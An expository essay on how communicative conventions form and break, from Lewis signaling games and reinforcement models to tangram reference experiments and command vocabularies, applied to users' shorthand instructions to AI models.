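# How people and AI assistants form communicative conventions, and why these break

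## What makes a signal a convention

Communicative conventions are ways of using words, formats and gestures that work because the people who use them expect one another to use them in the same way. They also form between people and AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Suppose someone pastes a draft email into an assistant and types "tidy this up". Literally, this means to make the email neater, but it doesn't specify how much to change. If the person has already typed it thirty times in one long conversation, and each time the assistant corrected only the spelling, they now rely on that precedent. "Tidy this up" has become the signal for a light correction, and the person types something else when they want a heavy rewrite.

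An instruction like this is a conventional signal. Its effect depends on precedent or agreement, so a paraphrase with the same literal meaning may have a different effect. "Make this neater," for example, might produce a rather different email. The person and the assistant can also have different ideas of what the precedent is, and the wording won't reveal the difference. Most of the tools for thinking about this come from the American philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) took up an old puzzle about language. Words seem to get their meanings by agreement, yet the first speakers had no words in which to agree.

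### Lewis's signaling game

Lewis's answer starts from a game between two players who want the same outcome. The sender knows the state of the world but cannot act on it. The receiver can act but sees only the signal the sender chooses, which has no meaning at the start. Both players win if the receiver performs the one right act for that state, and otherwise neither gets anything.

The smallest interesting version has two states, two signals and two acts, as in an example from the American Revolution. According to Boston's Old North Church (Old North, 2020), Paul Revere suggested a code using lanterns in its steeple to tell riders across the river which way the British troops were coming: one lantern for the land route, two for the water. The sexton who hangs the lanterns is the sender, the riders are the receiver, and the right act is to raise the alarm about the route the troops are taking.

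A strategy for the sender is a rule that fixes a signal for each state, and there are four such rules. The receiver likewise has four rules for turning signals into acts. If land and sea are equally likely, the sixteen pairings succeed this often:

| Sexton's rule | Riders read one as land, two as sea | Riders read one as sea, two as land | Riders always prepare for land | Riders always prepare for sea |
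|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for land, two for sea | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Two for land, one for sea | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Always one | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always two | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Two pairings of sender and receiver strategies lead to the right act in every state. Lewis called such a pairing a signaling system. With two equally likely states and a payoff of 1 for success, each player's expected payoff is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. One of the two systems is Revere's code and the other is the same code with the signals swapped, and nothing about lanterns makes either one better.

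Players can get stuck in some of the 50% pairings. Suppose the sexton hangs one lantern every night whatever the troops do, and the riders have learned to ignore it and always prepare for the land route. Their expected payoff is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. If only the sexton changed, the riders would still prepare for the land route, and if only the riders changed, they would still see one lantern every night and learn nothing from it. Game theorists call a pairing in which neither side gains by changing alone a Nash equilibrium. This kind is a pooling equilibrium, because the sender uses the same signal for different states.

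When the two states are equally likely, the trap is easy to escape. The riders lose nothing by deciding that two lanterns, if they ever appear, will mean sea, and once they have decided that, the sexton gains by hanging two when the troops come by sea. Skyrms reports in *Signals* that in evolutionary models with equally likely states, every equilibrium except the signaling systems is unstable. The trap is harder to escape when one state is more likely. If the troops come by sea nine times in ten, riders who ignore the steeple and always prepare for sea are already right 90% of the time, so they have much less to gain from learning a code.

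### When the two sides use different codes

The two zeros in the table matter most for what follows. In both cases, the sexton and the riders follow workable but opposite codes. For example, if the sexton hangs two lanterns for sea and the riders take two lanterns to mean land, the riders guard the wrong road every time. If they ignored the lanterns and tossed a coin, they would be right half the time.

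Suppose there are N equally likely states, N signals and N acts. A signaling system gives each state its own signal. The first state can have any of the N signals, the second any of the remaining N − 1, and so on, which makes N! possible systems (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N). There are 2 systems for two states, 6 for three and 40,320 for eight. If the sender and the receiver each pick a system at random, the receiver gets a given state right only if both systems attach the same signal to it, which has a 1/N chance. They therefore succeed 1/N of the time on average, or 10% with ten states. The expected number of states on which their systems agree is N × 1/N = 1, however large N is. With three states, one of the receiver's six possible systems matches the sender's on every state, three match it on one state and two match it on none, for an average of one.

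A receiver with the wrong code succeeds 1/N of the time, no better than one who ignores the signal and always takes the same action. But the receiver who ignores the signal knows it is guessing and has a reason to ask, while the one with the wrong code acts as if informed, because under that code the signal settles what to do.

The receiver is right to trust the signal, even though it will sometimes misread it. If it gives probability q to the partner sharing its system, and otherwise treats the partner's system as a random draw, then following the signal succeeds with probability q + (1 − q)/N, where N is the number of states. This beats guessing whenever q is above zero. With ten states and q at 0.9, the receiver succeeds 91% of the time. The failures occur with the roughly one partner in ten who uses a different system, where following the signal goes wrong nine times out of ten.

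Real codes are seldom random. Lewis drew heavily on the economist Thomas Schelling, who had found that people can often coordinate without talking because one option stands out. When Schelling asked pairs to name heads or tails, with a prize for naming the same one, 16 of 22 people in one role and 15 of 22 in the other chose heads. Similarly, "tidy" suggests a lighter edit than "rewrite", so a user and an assistant with no shared history will agree on its meaning more often than chance. Codes are closest to random when nothing about a label favors one reading over another, as with "mode 2" or a single letter.

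### Lewis's definition

Lewis used games of this kind to define convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition, which applies to a regularity R in how members of a population behave in a recurring situation. The definition requires that everyone conforms to R, expects everyone else to conform, and has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. Everyone must also want general conformity to R so long as nearly all the others conform. There must be an alternative, R′, that nobody could follow at the same time as R, and everyone would likewise have wanted general conformity to R′ if nearly all the others had been following it. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

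The clause about R′ captures what people mean when they call conventions arbitrary. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would work just as well if everyone did it. Sleeping has no such alternative, so it is not a convention even though everybody does it. *Convention for One Thought* (2026), which describes Lewis's account as still arguably the received view in philosophy, gives the example of greetings: some groups shake hands, some bow and some kiss on the cheek. In the case of the email, R is using "tidy this up" for a light correction, and R′ would be using it for a full rewrite and another phrase for a light correction. Because either would work, a newcomer, such as a colleague or a different assistant, cannot tell from the task alone which one is in force. A convention is therefore a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, where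 another regularity would have worked as well.

Philosophers have since attacked nearly every clause of Lewis's definition, and a couple of their objections matter when one party is a program. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe for religious reasons that their language is the only possible one (recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He held that their language is still conventional, since a convention requires that an alternative exist, not that the participants know of it. Other critics reject the requirement of common knowledge. O'Connor (2021), in *Measuring Conventionality*, points out that in evolutionary models a group can settle into a self-reinforcing pattern that might have been otherwise, without common knowledge or elaborate expectations about each other's expectations. On this looser view, one can ask whether an assistant's responses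 follow a convention without first deciding whether the assistant expects or prefers anything in Lewis's full sense.

### Building a code by trial and error

Lewis's players reason about each other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms asked how far much simpler players would get by only repeating what had worked. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021) explains the usual model with urns, as does *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025). The sender has an urn for each state, each starting with one ball marked *a* and one marked *b*. The receiver has an urn for each signal, each starting with one ball for each act. In every round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal marked on it. The receiver draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act marked on it. After a success, each player returns the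 ball to its urn and adds another of the same kind. After a failure, they only return the balls.

The first round succeeds with probability ½. If it succeeds in state 1 with signal *a*, the sender's urn for state 1 then holds two balls for *a* and one for the other signal, and the receiver's urn for *a* holds two balls for act 1 and one for act 2. The next time state 1 comes up, the chance of success is ⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ½ = 11/18, or about 61%. In state 2, the chance falls to 5/12, or about 42%, because the receiver is now less likely to perform act 2 on seeing *a*. Averaged over both states, the chance of success is 37/72, or about 51.4%.

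That is a small edge over a coin toss, but it grows because success makes further success more likely. Early luck decides which of the two systems the players reach. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, credit Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov (2009) with the first rigorous proof that this rule eventually produces an optimal signaling system when there are two states, two signals and two acts.

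The guarantee does not extend to larger games. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, ran the urn model a thousand times for each size of game, with a million rounds per run, and counted a run as a failure if fewer than 80% of its rounds succeeded. With two states, three runs failed, but all three reached 80% when continued. The failure rate was 9.6% with three states, 21.9% with four, and 59.4% with eight, though every failed run still did better than chance.

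One of Barrett's three-state runs got stuck in partial pooling, in which signals carry some information but don't distinguish all the states. In state A, the sender used signal 0 about 56% of the time and signal 2 about 44%, and the receiver correctly performed act A on either. States B and C shared the remaining signal, on which the receiver performed act B 62% of the time and act C 38%. The pair therefore succeeded every time in state A, 62% of the time in B and 38% in C, or two thirds of the time overall. They would do better if they used signal 2 only for C, but both would have to change at the same time. A sender who tries signal 2 in state C gets act A and no reward, and a receiver who tries act C on signal 2 will nearly always find that the state was A.

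More practice does not reliably fix this problem. Barrett ran a hundred four-state simulations of a hundred million rounds each, and 19% were still stuck at the end. Hu and colleagues proved that learning has a positive probability of ending in each of these imperfect systems, so the stuck runs had not merely stopped too early. Learning fails more often when some states are more common than others. When one of three states came up 80% of the time and the other two 10% each, none of Barrett's hundred runs reached a signaling system, and 37 of them ended with a success rate of 80%, no better than always guessing the common state. With an AI assistant, the equivalent would be that something a user rarely wants never gets its own phrase.

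Much of this is due to the learning rule, though, and other rules do better. When Barrett's four-state players also removed a ball after each failure, the share of successful runs rose from 78.1% to 99.2%. When they removed two balls per failure, it fell to 76.0%. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* studies players who keep a rule while it works and change it only after several failures in a row, which is roughly how people in laboratory experiments seem to behave. If at least one player waits for a second failure before changing, the pair reaches a signaling system with probability 1 in a game of any size. Players who switch after a single failure adapt faster, but one misread signal can make both of them abandon a working code. Shearer, in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, proves that another simple rule always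 reaches an optimal system, even with unequal states. Neural networks trained together also develop their own codes. In all these cases, both sides find out after every round whether the act was right.

### Passing the salt

Unlike the signals in Lewis's game, the words people type to an assistant already have meanings, which makes it harder to say when an instruction has become conventional. The linguist Jerry Morgan (1978), in *Two types of convention in indirect speech acts*, separated conventions of language, which give a sentence its literal meaning, from conventions of usage, which govern what people use a sentence with that meaning to do. For example, "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about someone's abilities, but at dinner it is a request for salt. A listener could in principle infer the request by reasoning that the speaker can see they are able to pass the salt,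 and so must want it. On Morgan's account, nobody needs to do so any more, because using the phrase to ask for salt has become conventional, even though its literal meaning hasn't changed.

In one of the five telephone experiments in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (1979), the psychologist Herbert Clark measured how much exact wording matters. A caller asked 150 bank clerks for the interest rate on a savings account. A third of them heard "Can you tell me", a third "Are you able to tell me", and a third "Can you please tell me". The first two mean practically the same thing, yet 16% of the clerks who heard "Can you" answered the literal question with a "yes" or the like, compared with 35% of those who heard "Are you able". With "please" added to "Can you", the figure was 8%. Nearly all the clerks in every group gave the rate, so the paraphrase still worked as a request, but more clerks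 took its literal question seriously.

Thirty merchants were asked by phone, "Would you mind telling me what time you close tonight?" Seven responded to "Would you mind" before giving the time, and six of those seven said yes, which literally meant that they did mind. Clark suggests that they were answering an easier question, "Will you tell me?", which "Would you mind telling me" had come to stand for.

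Hinkelman and Allen's 1989 paper *Two Constraints on Speech Act Ambiguity* criticized computer programs that interpreted requests by working out the speaker's plan, because they missed the conventional side of requests. Hinkelman and Allen's system used patterns in the wording to suggest possible readings, then used reasoning about plans to rule out the unsuitable ones.

So "Can you pass the salt?" is conventional, but it is also a sensible way to ask for salt, and someone who didn't know the custom could probably work out what it meant. Arbitrariness comes in degrees. O'Connor proposes measuring it by how uncertain the outcome was before the convention emerged. The measure is the entropy in bits, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each convention that could have emerged. An even choice between driving on the left and on the right gives 1 bit. If one outcome had been 99% likely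 from the start, the result would be 0.08 bits. For Lewis's game with N states and all N! systems equally likely, it is 1 bit for two states and about 15 for eight. O'Connor concedes that the number depends on which alternatives are listed, so for ordinary phrases the measure is more useful as a way of thinking than as a measurement. As a request for a light correction, "tidy this up" would score low and "mode 2" would score high.

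### The paraphrase test

This suggests testing an instruction to an assistant by paraphrasing it, without changing its literal meaning, and checking whether the response stays the same. If "tidy this up" gets a light correction and "make this neater" does too, the literal meaning and the situation may be enough to explain the response. If "make this neater" gets a rewrite instead, the light correction depended on the particular phrase.

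Assistants often give different answers to identical requests, so a fair test requires many tries with each wording. A language model may also react to a small change of wording for reasons unrelated to any precedent, so a difference is evidence of a convention only alongside some history of use or agreement. The test can also miss a convention that is loose enough to cover several wordings, such as "tidy", "neaten" and "clean up".

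What counts as "the same literal meaning" is also disputed. Lepore and Stone, in *Explicit Indirection*, reject the traditional picture of the salt example and argue that grammar encodes the indirect meaning. "Please" fits naturally into "I'd like a drink please" but sounds wrong in "I'm thirsty please", although both can be ways of getting a drink, and "Are you capable of passing the salt?" does not regularly work as a request. If they are right, "Can you" and "Are you capable of" never had quite the same meaning, and the test partly detects ordinary grammar. Their argument is good for phrases that a whole language shares, but much weaker for "tidy this up" between one user and one assistant, because no rule of English determines whether that means a light correction or a rewrite.

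### Silent failure

Suppose the user with the thirty tidied emails starts a new conversation, where the assistant cannot see earlier conversations, and types the same three words. The assistant rewrites the whole email and turns a deliberately vague promise into a definite one. The new version reads well, and the user, who has stopped checking, sends it. This is a silent failure, in which the receiver of a signal acts on a wrong reading, no error appears, and neither side notices at the time.

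Mismatched codes can easily produce such failures. If the sexton had hung five lanterns, the riders would have known that something was wrong, because five lanterns had no meaning in their code. But two lanterns have a meaning in both of the possible codes, so riders with the wrong one would have had no reason for doubt until they saw where the troops were. Similarly, "tidy this up" is an ordinary request on either reading and leads to a respectable-looking email, so only a comparison with what the user wanted could expose the mistake.

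The learning models depend on that comparison. In the urn model, a failure that the players notice leaves the urns unchanged, and under the stricter rules it makes the players less likely to repeat what they just did. If both players mistake a failure for a success, each adds a ball for the choice they just made, and the misreading becomes a little more likely next time.

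## How pairs of people invent signs and shorten names

The players in the urn model can only repeat what has worked. People can also guess what a partner probably means, and they can point, protest and lose patience. In experimental semiotics, psychologists study how two people settle on a code by giving them a task that requires communication and preventing them from using language. In an older kind of experiment, the two people can talk, and researchers track how their names for things change as they describe the same pictures many times.

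### Signs made from nothing

*An Experimental Study of the Emergence of Human Communication Systems* (Galantucci, 2005) reports an experiment in which ten pairs of strangers played a video game from separate places. Each player moved a figure through four connected rooms, which were laid out in a square and had different icons on their floors. Players saw only the room their own figure was in. The two figures started each round in different rooms, and the pair won if the figures ended up in the same room and neither had changed rooms more than once. A pair could win half the rounds by guessing.

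The pair started with 50 points and had to reach 100. They gained 2 points for each win and lost 4 for each loss, so they had to win more than two thirds of the rounds to gain anything. They also lost a point every minute. Nobody told them to communicate, but each had a stylus and a small pad whose marks appeared on both screens. The pad transmitted only the sideways movement of the stylus, while the mark drifted down the screen and soon faded, so letters, numerals and drawings came out as squiggles.

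Nine of the ten pairs reached 100 points, the fastest in 15 minutes and the slowest in 160. To check that the signs were responsible for this success, Galantucci had eight of these pairs play for five minutes without the pad and then five minutes with it. On average they scored −16.5 points without it and 22.5 with it.

Some pairs found their signs much as the urn players do. A player saw a mark, wandered into a room, found the partner there, and later tried the same mark to see what the partner would do. Other pairs stopped playing and toured the rooms together, agreeing on a mark for each. A player might bump the figure against the icon on the floor while drawing, to show what the mark referred to. The four pairs that toured the rooms finished in 32 minutes on average. Four other pairs averaged 99 minutes, excluding one that needed repeated prompting from the experimenter.

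The pairs chose whether to take a tour, so the tours may not fully explain the better results. In a later version of the game with sixteen pairs, those that paused more often between rounds to exchange signs made less progress. During many of these exchanges, the figures were in different rooms, so neither player could see what the other was referring to. One player drew an upward stroke for "up" and a downward stroke for "down", which looked identical on the screen, and grew frustrated when the other player didn't understand.

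The codes varied a lot. One pair drew as many dashes as the icon had corners, and others imitated its shape. In two pairs, players drew a vertical line on the left or right of the panel to show which side of the map they were on. This left two possible rooms, but the partner could usually work out what to do from their own position and the layout of the map.

Two of the pairs had nearly the same code. Both numbered the rooms and drew as many lines as the room's number, but one pair counted counterclockwise from the top right, and the other counted from left to right, starting at the top. If a player from one pair had met a player from the other, every sign would have looked familiar to both, but they would have agreed only about the two bottom rooms and mixed up the two top ones.

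In the pair that failed, one player used the same sign for the room the figure was in and for the room it was about to enter. The partner kept making mistakes and tried many times to settle what the signs meant, but the first player ignored every attempt. When the partner began using the signs in the same way, the first player misread them too. After more than 160 minutes, their score was close to zero and the partner had stopped cooperating. The first player seems never to have realized that the signs were ambiguous, and complained that the partner's personality had changed, or that this was perhaps a different person.

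Eight of the successful pairs went on to games with nine and then sixteen rooms, where they scored by meeting in a room that contained prey. They rarely started a new code. The pair that counted counterclockwise eventually drew as many as sixteen lines, though both players could see this had become impractical. In many pairs, the sign for a room also came to mean roughly "come here, I've found the prey". After that, players could no longer use it just to report where they were, because their partner would take it as a summons.

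Most of these signs had some link to what they stood for, which gave the partner a chance of guessing them. Cheng, Kuo and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Emergence of Symbolic Communication*, measured how much such a link helps. In each of thirteen pairs, a teacher had to convey a rule such as "touch all objects that are small" to a student only by moving a car on a screen. Students understood 81% of the signs that resembled their meaning, such as tracing a shape, and 68% of those that pointed to something, such as driving into it. They understood only 28% of the arbitrary signs.

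The teachers still invented arbitrary signs, often because pointing would have been ambiguous. If every small object on the map is also red, the student can't tell from the teacher touching them all which property matters. One teacher drove in a circle to indicate that the student had done something wrong, but the student thought it meant not to hit the shape they had just hit. The two meanings are equivalent when the mistake is hitting the wrong shape, so a pair could go a long time without noticing the difference, until the student made another kind of mistake.

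### Drawings that turn into symbols

In experiments published in 2007, Simon Garrod, Nicolas Fay and colleagues asked one person to draw a concept such as "drama" or "parliament", without letters or numbers, so that another could recognize it. The first drawings showed something connected with the concept. As concepts were repeated, the drawings became simpler and less like pictures, until the partner recognized them mainly by remembering earlier drawings.

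The drawings turned into symbols only when the person drawing and the person interpreting could interact; repetition alone was not enough. The change went further when they took turns drawing. People who had not taken part were slower to learn the finished signs than the people who had developed them. The signs had therefore become fully conventional, since their effect depended on a history that outsiders lacked. In a follow-up, Fay and colleagues found that communities of players kept their signs more picture-like than isolated pairs did, probably because such signs are easier to learn and remember.

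### One signal with opposite meanings

All these codes took time to build. *Instantaneous Conventions* (Misyak, Noguchi and Chater, 2016) tested whether people could communicate without a precedent, or even against one. The game had three boxes, each containing a banana or a scorpion. A sender could see inside the boxes and place tokens on them. A receiver then chose which boxes to open, using up one ax per box. Both players wanted as many bananas and as few scorpions as possible. Shadows showed how many bananas there were, but on some trials a wall hid the shadows from the receiver, and the sender knew when this happened.

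When there was one banana and one token, nearly everyone used the natural code of putting the token on the banana. With two bananas, one token and two axes, a token on one banana leaves the receiver to guess where the other is, but a token on the scorpion shows where both are if the receiver takes it as a warning. This works only if both players know that there are two bananas, and it has no advantage if the receiver has only one ax.

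Misyak and colleagues had 22 students play with a new anonymous partner on every trial. In a second experiment, 16 senders placed tokens on one day and 16 receivers interpreted them on another, and nobody found out what was in the chosen boxes. The figures show how often senders marked the scorpion when there were two bananas:

| Situation | Live partners | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| One token, two axes, shadows visible to both | 91% | 56% |
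| Two tokens | 2% | 0% |
| One token, wall hides the shadows from the receiver | 48% | 23% |
| One token, one ax | 32% | 38% |

With live partners, players most often marked the scorpion even on the first trial that called for it. A token could therefore mean "open this" on one trial and "don't open this" on the next, without any discussion. This is hard to explain by reinforcement, since a player who had learned only from past rewards would have kept putting tokens on bananas.

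The second experiment also shows how such reasoning fails. In the situation that favored marking the scorpion, senders meant the token as a warning 56% of the time. Receivers took it as a warning 45% of the time and as marking a banana 33% of the time. An algorithm matched senders with receivers at random, so these rates imply that in nearly one in five of these trials (0.56 × 0.33), the sender meant a warning and the receiver opened the scorpion's box. Neither learned of the mistake, because they received no feedback.

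Misyak and colleagues call these conventions, but that is debatable, because the token's meaning came from what both players could work out on the spot, not from precedent or agreement. The experiment is perhaps better evidence that people will drop a precedent when another reading makes more sense in the situation, as long as they can see that their partner can do the same.

### Describing the same pictures again and again

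When people can talk, they start with a language full of conventions and adapt it. The standard experiment is the repeated reference game, which dates from the 1960s. Researchers have since also given it to pairs with an AI partner. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) made one version of the game famous. In that version, two students sat at tables with an opaque screen between them, each with the same twelve cards showing tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put theirs in the same order.

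The figures have no ordinary names, so the first descriptions are long. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating beliefs in conversation*, report that one pair needed 54 words and six turns of speech for a figure in the first round, 11 words and two turns by the third, and four words and two turns by the sixth. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, give the example of "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" becoming "martini". People who have not heard the earlier rounds often cannot understand the final names.

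Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs used the task to argue that speakers and their partners share the work of referring to something. On their account, a speaker presents a description and the partner accepts, questions or repairs it before the two move on. If someone says they are staying until Monday, the partner may ask whether that means a week from tomorrow, and the first speaker confirms it. Speaker and partner try to keep their combined effort low, which psychologists call the principle of least collaborative effort. A director can therefore offer a rough description in a questioning tone and let the matcher decide whether it will do, which may take less total work than composing a perfect description.

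In *Grounding in communication* (1991), Clark and Susan Brennan named this process grounding. Partners use it to update their common ground, which is what they know they both know, including what they settled earlier in the exchange.

Grounding can fail because people mostly accept a description just by carrying on, which, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out, shows only that they believe they have understood it. In the picture task, a misplaced card can expose a misunderstanding. Ordinary conversation often has no such check, and people can even fail to notice that a conversation has stopped making sense.

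Descriptions, like the drawings, get shorter only when a partner responds. Hawkins and colleagues cite a 1966 study in which Krauss and Weinheimer prevented the listener from speaking. Speakers still shortened their descriptions if they could see that the listener was choosing correctly, and kept them long if the listener kept making errors. In a 1992 study by Hupet and Chantraine, people described the same pictures repeatedly for an imagined partner who would read the descriptions later. Those descriptions did not get shorter, and some got longer.

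### Conceptual pacts

Brennan and Clark (1996) argued that partners who settle on a name form a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement to see and name a thing in one way. In one of their experiments, recounted by Hawkins and colleagues, speakers called the only shoe in a set of objects "the shoe". When the other objects were shoes too, speakers switched to a name such as "the pennyloafer". After the original set came back, many kept saying "the pennyloafer", although the shorter "the shoe" would again have been enough.

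The pact is specific to the two people who made it. When Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark replaced the matcher with a newcomer after six rounds, directors went back to long descriptions, then shortened them again with the new partner. Throughout, matchers failed to understand only about 2.3% of the time, so the directors evidently judged well how much each partner needed to hear.

Listeners also keep track of which partner they agreed on a name with. In *When conceptual pacts are broken* (2003), Metzing and Brennan had a speaker and a listener agree on names for a set of objects. Then either that speaker or a new one, who had made no such agreement, used a different name for one of the objects. Listeners were slower to look at the object when the original speaker changed the name, but not when a new speaker used a different one. They seem to have expected the original speaker to keep to the agreed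 name unless referring to something else.

The effect in this experiment was a delay, not a misunderstanding, and psychologists still disagree about how and when pacts with a particular partner affect comprehension. But the result complicates the paraphrase test. If someone who has always said "tidy this up" suddenly says "make this neater", a human partner may reasonably suspect that they want something different, even though the two phrases could seem equivalent coming from a stranger.

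### A model of how partners learn

Hawkins and colleagues built a mathematical model that explains both why descriptions get shorter and why they get longer again with a new partner. The speaker in the model is unsure what the listener takes each word to mean, and gives a probability to each lexicon the listener might have. If the listener has lexicon φ, the value of using utterance u to pick out object o is

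U = (1 − w) × log L(o | u, φ) − w × c(u)

Here L is the probability that a listener with that lexicon chooses the right object, c is the number of words, and w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the speaker cares about brevity. The speaker averages this value over the possible lexicons and tends to pick the utterance with the highest average.

Suppose the speaker wants the listener to choose a square rather than a circle, and has two words that each have a 55% chance of meaning "square" to the listener and a 45% chance of meaning "circle". One word misleads the listener 45% of the time. If the speaker says both, they mislead the listener only when both mean "circle", which has a probability of 0.45², or about 20%. About half the time the two words contradict each other, and the listener guesses. The logarithm makes the penalty for a guess much smaller than the penalty for a confident mistake,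 so it can be worth saying both.

To put numbers on this, let w be 0.24, as in Hawkins and colleagues' simulations, and assume that a listener who understands the words as "square" picks the square 99% of the time and one who understands them as "circle" picks it 1% of the time. The values are then as follows, with the better choice being the one closer to zero:

| Chance that each word means "square" to the listener | Value of one word | Value of both words |
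|---|---|---|
| 55% | −1.82 | −1.45 |
| 95% | −0.42 | −0.55 |

With these assumptions, one word becomes the better choice once the speaker is about 89% sure of it. The speaker becomes more confident by watching the listener, since each correct choice makes it more likely that the listener has a lexicon in which the words mean "square". In a thousand simulated pairs, the average description fell from about 1.5 words to about 1, and which word remained was a matter of chance. Simple reinforcement doesn't easily explain this, because rewarding a long description only makes the speaker more likely to repeat it.

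A single misunderstanding can push two partners in opposite directions. Suppose the speaker uses a new word for the square and the listener picks the circle. When both see the result, the listener concludes that the speaker uses the word for the square, and the speaker concludes that the listener takes it to mean the circle. If each then adopts the other's meaning, they still disagree. To help them recover, the model gives less weight to older rounds. In the simulations, an observation lost a fifth of its weight each round, so one from five rounds ago counted about a third as much as the latest.

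### From one partner to a population

The speaker must also decide what to expect from a stranger. For this the model has two levels, a lexicon φₖ for each partner k and a set of expectations Θ about the whole community. After observing data Dₖ with partner k, the speaker updates both by Bayes' rule:

P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) × P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Θ)

The first term on the right measures how well a lexicon explains what the partner did, the second measures how common that lexicon would be in a given kind of community, and the third measures how plausible that kind of community was to begin with.

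In a simplified version, the speaker doesn't know what share of people use a particular word for the square, and treats every share as equally likely. If the first partner uses it that way, the chance that the next person does too is 2/3. After two such partners it is 3/4, and after three it is 4/5. The speaker can be almost certain about the old partner and still be well below the 89% certainty needed to use one word with a new partner.

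Hawkins and colleagues compared this two-level model with two simpler ones: a single lexicon for everybody, which would have speakers go on using the short name with a stranger, and separate learning about each partner, which would have them start from scratch every time. They put 92 participants in groups of four, and each person described the same four tangrams with each of the other three in turn. Descriptions got shorter with each partner and longer when the partner changed, but the first description for each new partner was shorter than the first for the previous one. Only the two-level model predicts all three effects.

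The names also spread within each group, as people who were not currently partners increasingly used the same words for a figure. Fay and colleagues had earlier seen a similar pattern with drawings, though in only four groups of eight people.

The simulated speakers had at most two words to combine, and real first descriptions are far more varied, so the model captures the general process better than its details. It may still help explain why people easily mistake a private habit for a general one. Someone who has worked out a phrase with only one assistant may be right to rely on it there, yet have little reason to expect it to work with others.

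### Agreed names and new objects

A pact may also extend to things the partners have never discussed. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 151 pairs of people. Each person first described 20 tangrams alone. The partners then played a five-round reference game with ten different tangrams. Five of these appeared in every round and five appeared only once. Afterwards the partners described the original 20 again. Each tangram in the game looked like two of those 20, so a pair that had agreed to call one figure "man" might later use the same idea for its lookalikes.

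Partners' descriptions of figures they had never discussed became more alike, which suggests that an agreed name, unlike a person's name, can extend beyond the figure it was made for. The effect was small, an increase of about 0.03 in a similarity score that is 1 for identical descriptions. The more a new figure looked like one from the game, the closer its description stayed to what people had said in the game, though the similarity fell unevenly as the figures looked less alike.

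It is less clear how much of this came from the agreed names. The increase seemed larger for lookalikes of figures that partners had discussed five times than for lookalikes of those discussed once. The 95% interval for that difference reached zero, but the Bayes factor favored a difference by about 15 to 1. Some of the convergence may come from talking about any such figures together. Either way, partners can apply a precedent to cases beyond the one that set it, and one partner may extend it further than the other.

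Maeda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gesturing Toward Abstraction*, studied instructions for building things, which are closer to what people ask of an assistant. In their online experiment, an instructor saw two four-block towers and typed directions to a builder. The same three towers recurred in different pairs. At first instructors went block by block, with messages such as "two blocks placed horizontally side by side". By the fourth repetition they wrote things like "upside down U" and "long C".

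References to single blocks fell from 7.3 to 3.6 per trial, while references to whole towers rose from 0.6 to 1.1. Accuracy rose from 0.88 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 is a perfect copy. These figures somewhat overstate how well people do, because Maeda and colleagues excluded 24 of the 73 pairs for building too inaccurately or for reporting confusion or a lack of fluency in English. Different pairs' vocabularies also became more different over the session, so a builder who had learned one instructor's terms would have been less prepared for another's.

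In a second experiment with 40 people, instructors could use speech and hand gestures, which reached the builder through an augmented-reality headset. Instructors tended to introduce a name or gesture for a whole tower near the end of the first exchange, after explaining how to build it. In later rounds they started with that name or gesture. As they came to rely on these shortcuts, they more often gave the same information in both speech and gesture, especially when changing where a tower stood or which way it faced, which the builder could not have worked out from earlier rounds.

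## People teaching a machine an invented command language

People who name tangrams together adjust to each other as they talk. When a person gives commands to a computer, either the person or the machine may have to do most of the adjusting by learning the other's words.

### The vocabulary problem

For a long time, people usually had to learn the machine's command words. A designer picked a word for each command, and the command ran only if the user typed that word. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied how likely a newcomer was to guess that word by collecting the words people spontaneously used in five areas of computer use. In every area, two people favored the same word less than 20% of the time.

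Text editing was among the tasks where people agreed least on which words to use. The same four researchers had described that data earlier in *Statistical Semantics*, a 1983 paper in the Bell System Technical Journal's *Human Factors and Behavioral Science*. Forty-eight secretarial and high school students wrote instructions telling another typist how to correct a marked-up text. The text had 25 kinds of correction, such as deleting a word or moving a paragraph, with two examples of each. Two people used the same main verb for the same correction only 8% of the time. When the same person met the same kind of correction twice, they repeated the verb only 34% of the time.

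Choosing a better word doesn't help much. If pᵢ is the share of people who would use word i, the chance that two people match is Σ pᵢ². That sum includes the square of the most popular word's share, so the share cannot exceed the square root of the sum. With a match rate of 8%, the limit is 28%. Even if a designer picked the most popular verb, at least 72% of newcomers would use a different one, and estimates from the data were closer to 80%. Experts don't choose better words either. When cooks of different skill wrote index words for recipes, the experts' words matched other people's no more often than the novices' did.

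The match rate also gives a rough minimum for how arbitrary command names are on O'Connor's measure, the entropy of the possible outcomes, because entropy is never less than −log₂ of the match rate. If each verb's chance of becoming the command equals its popularity, the name of an editing command has an entropy of at least 3.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for which side of the road to drive on.

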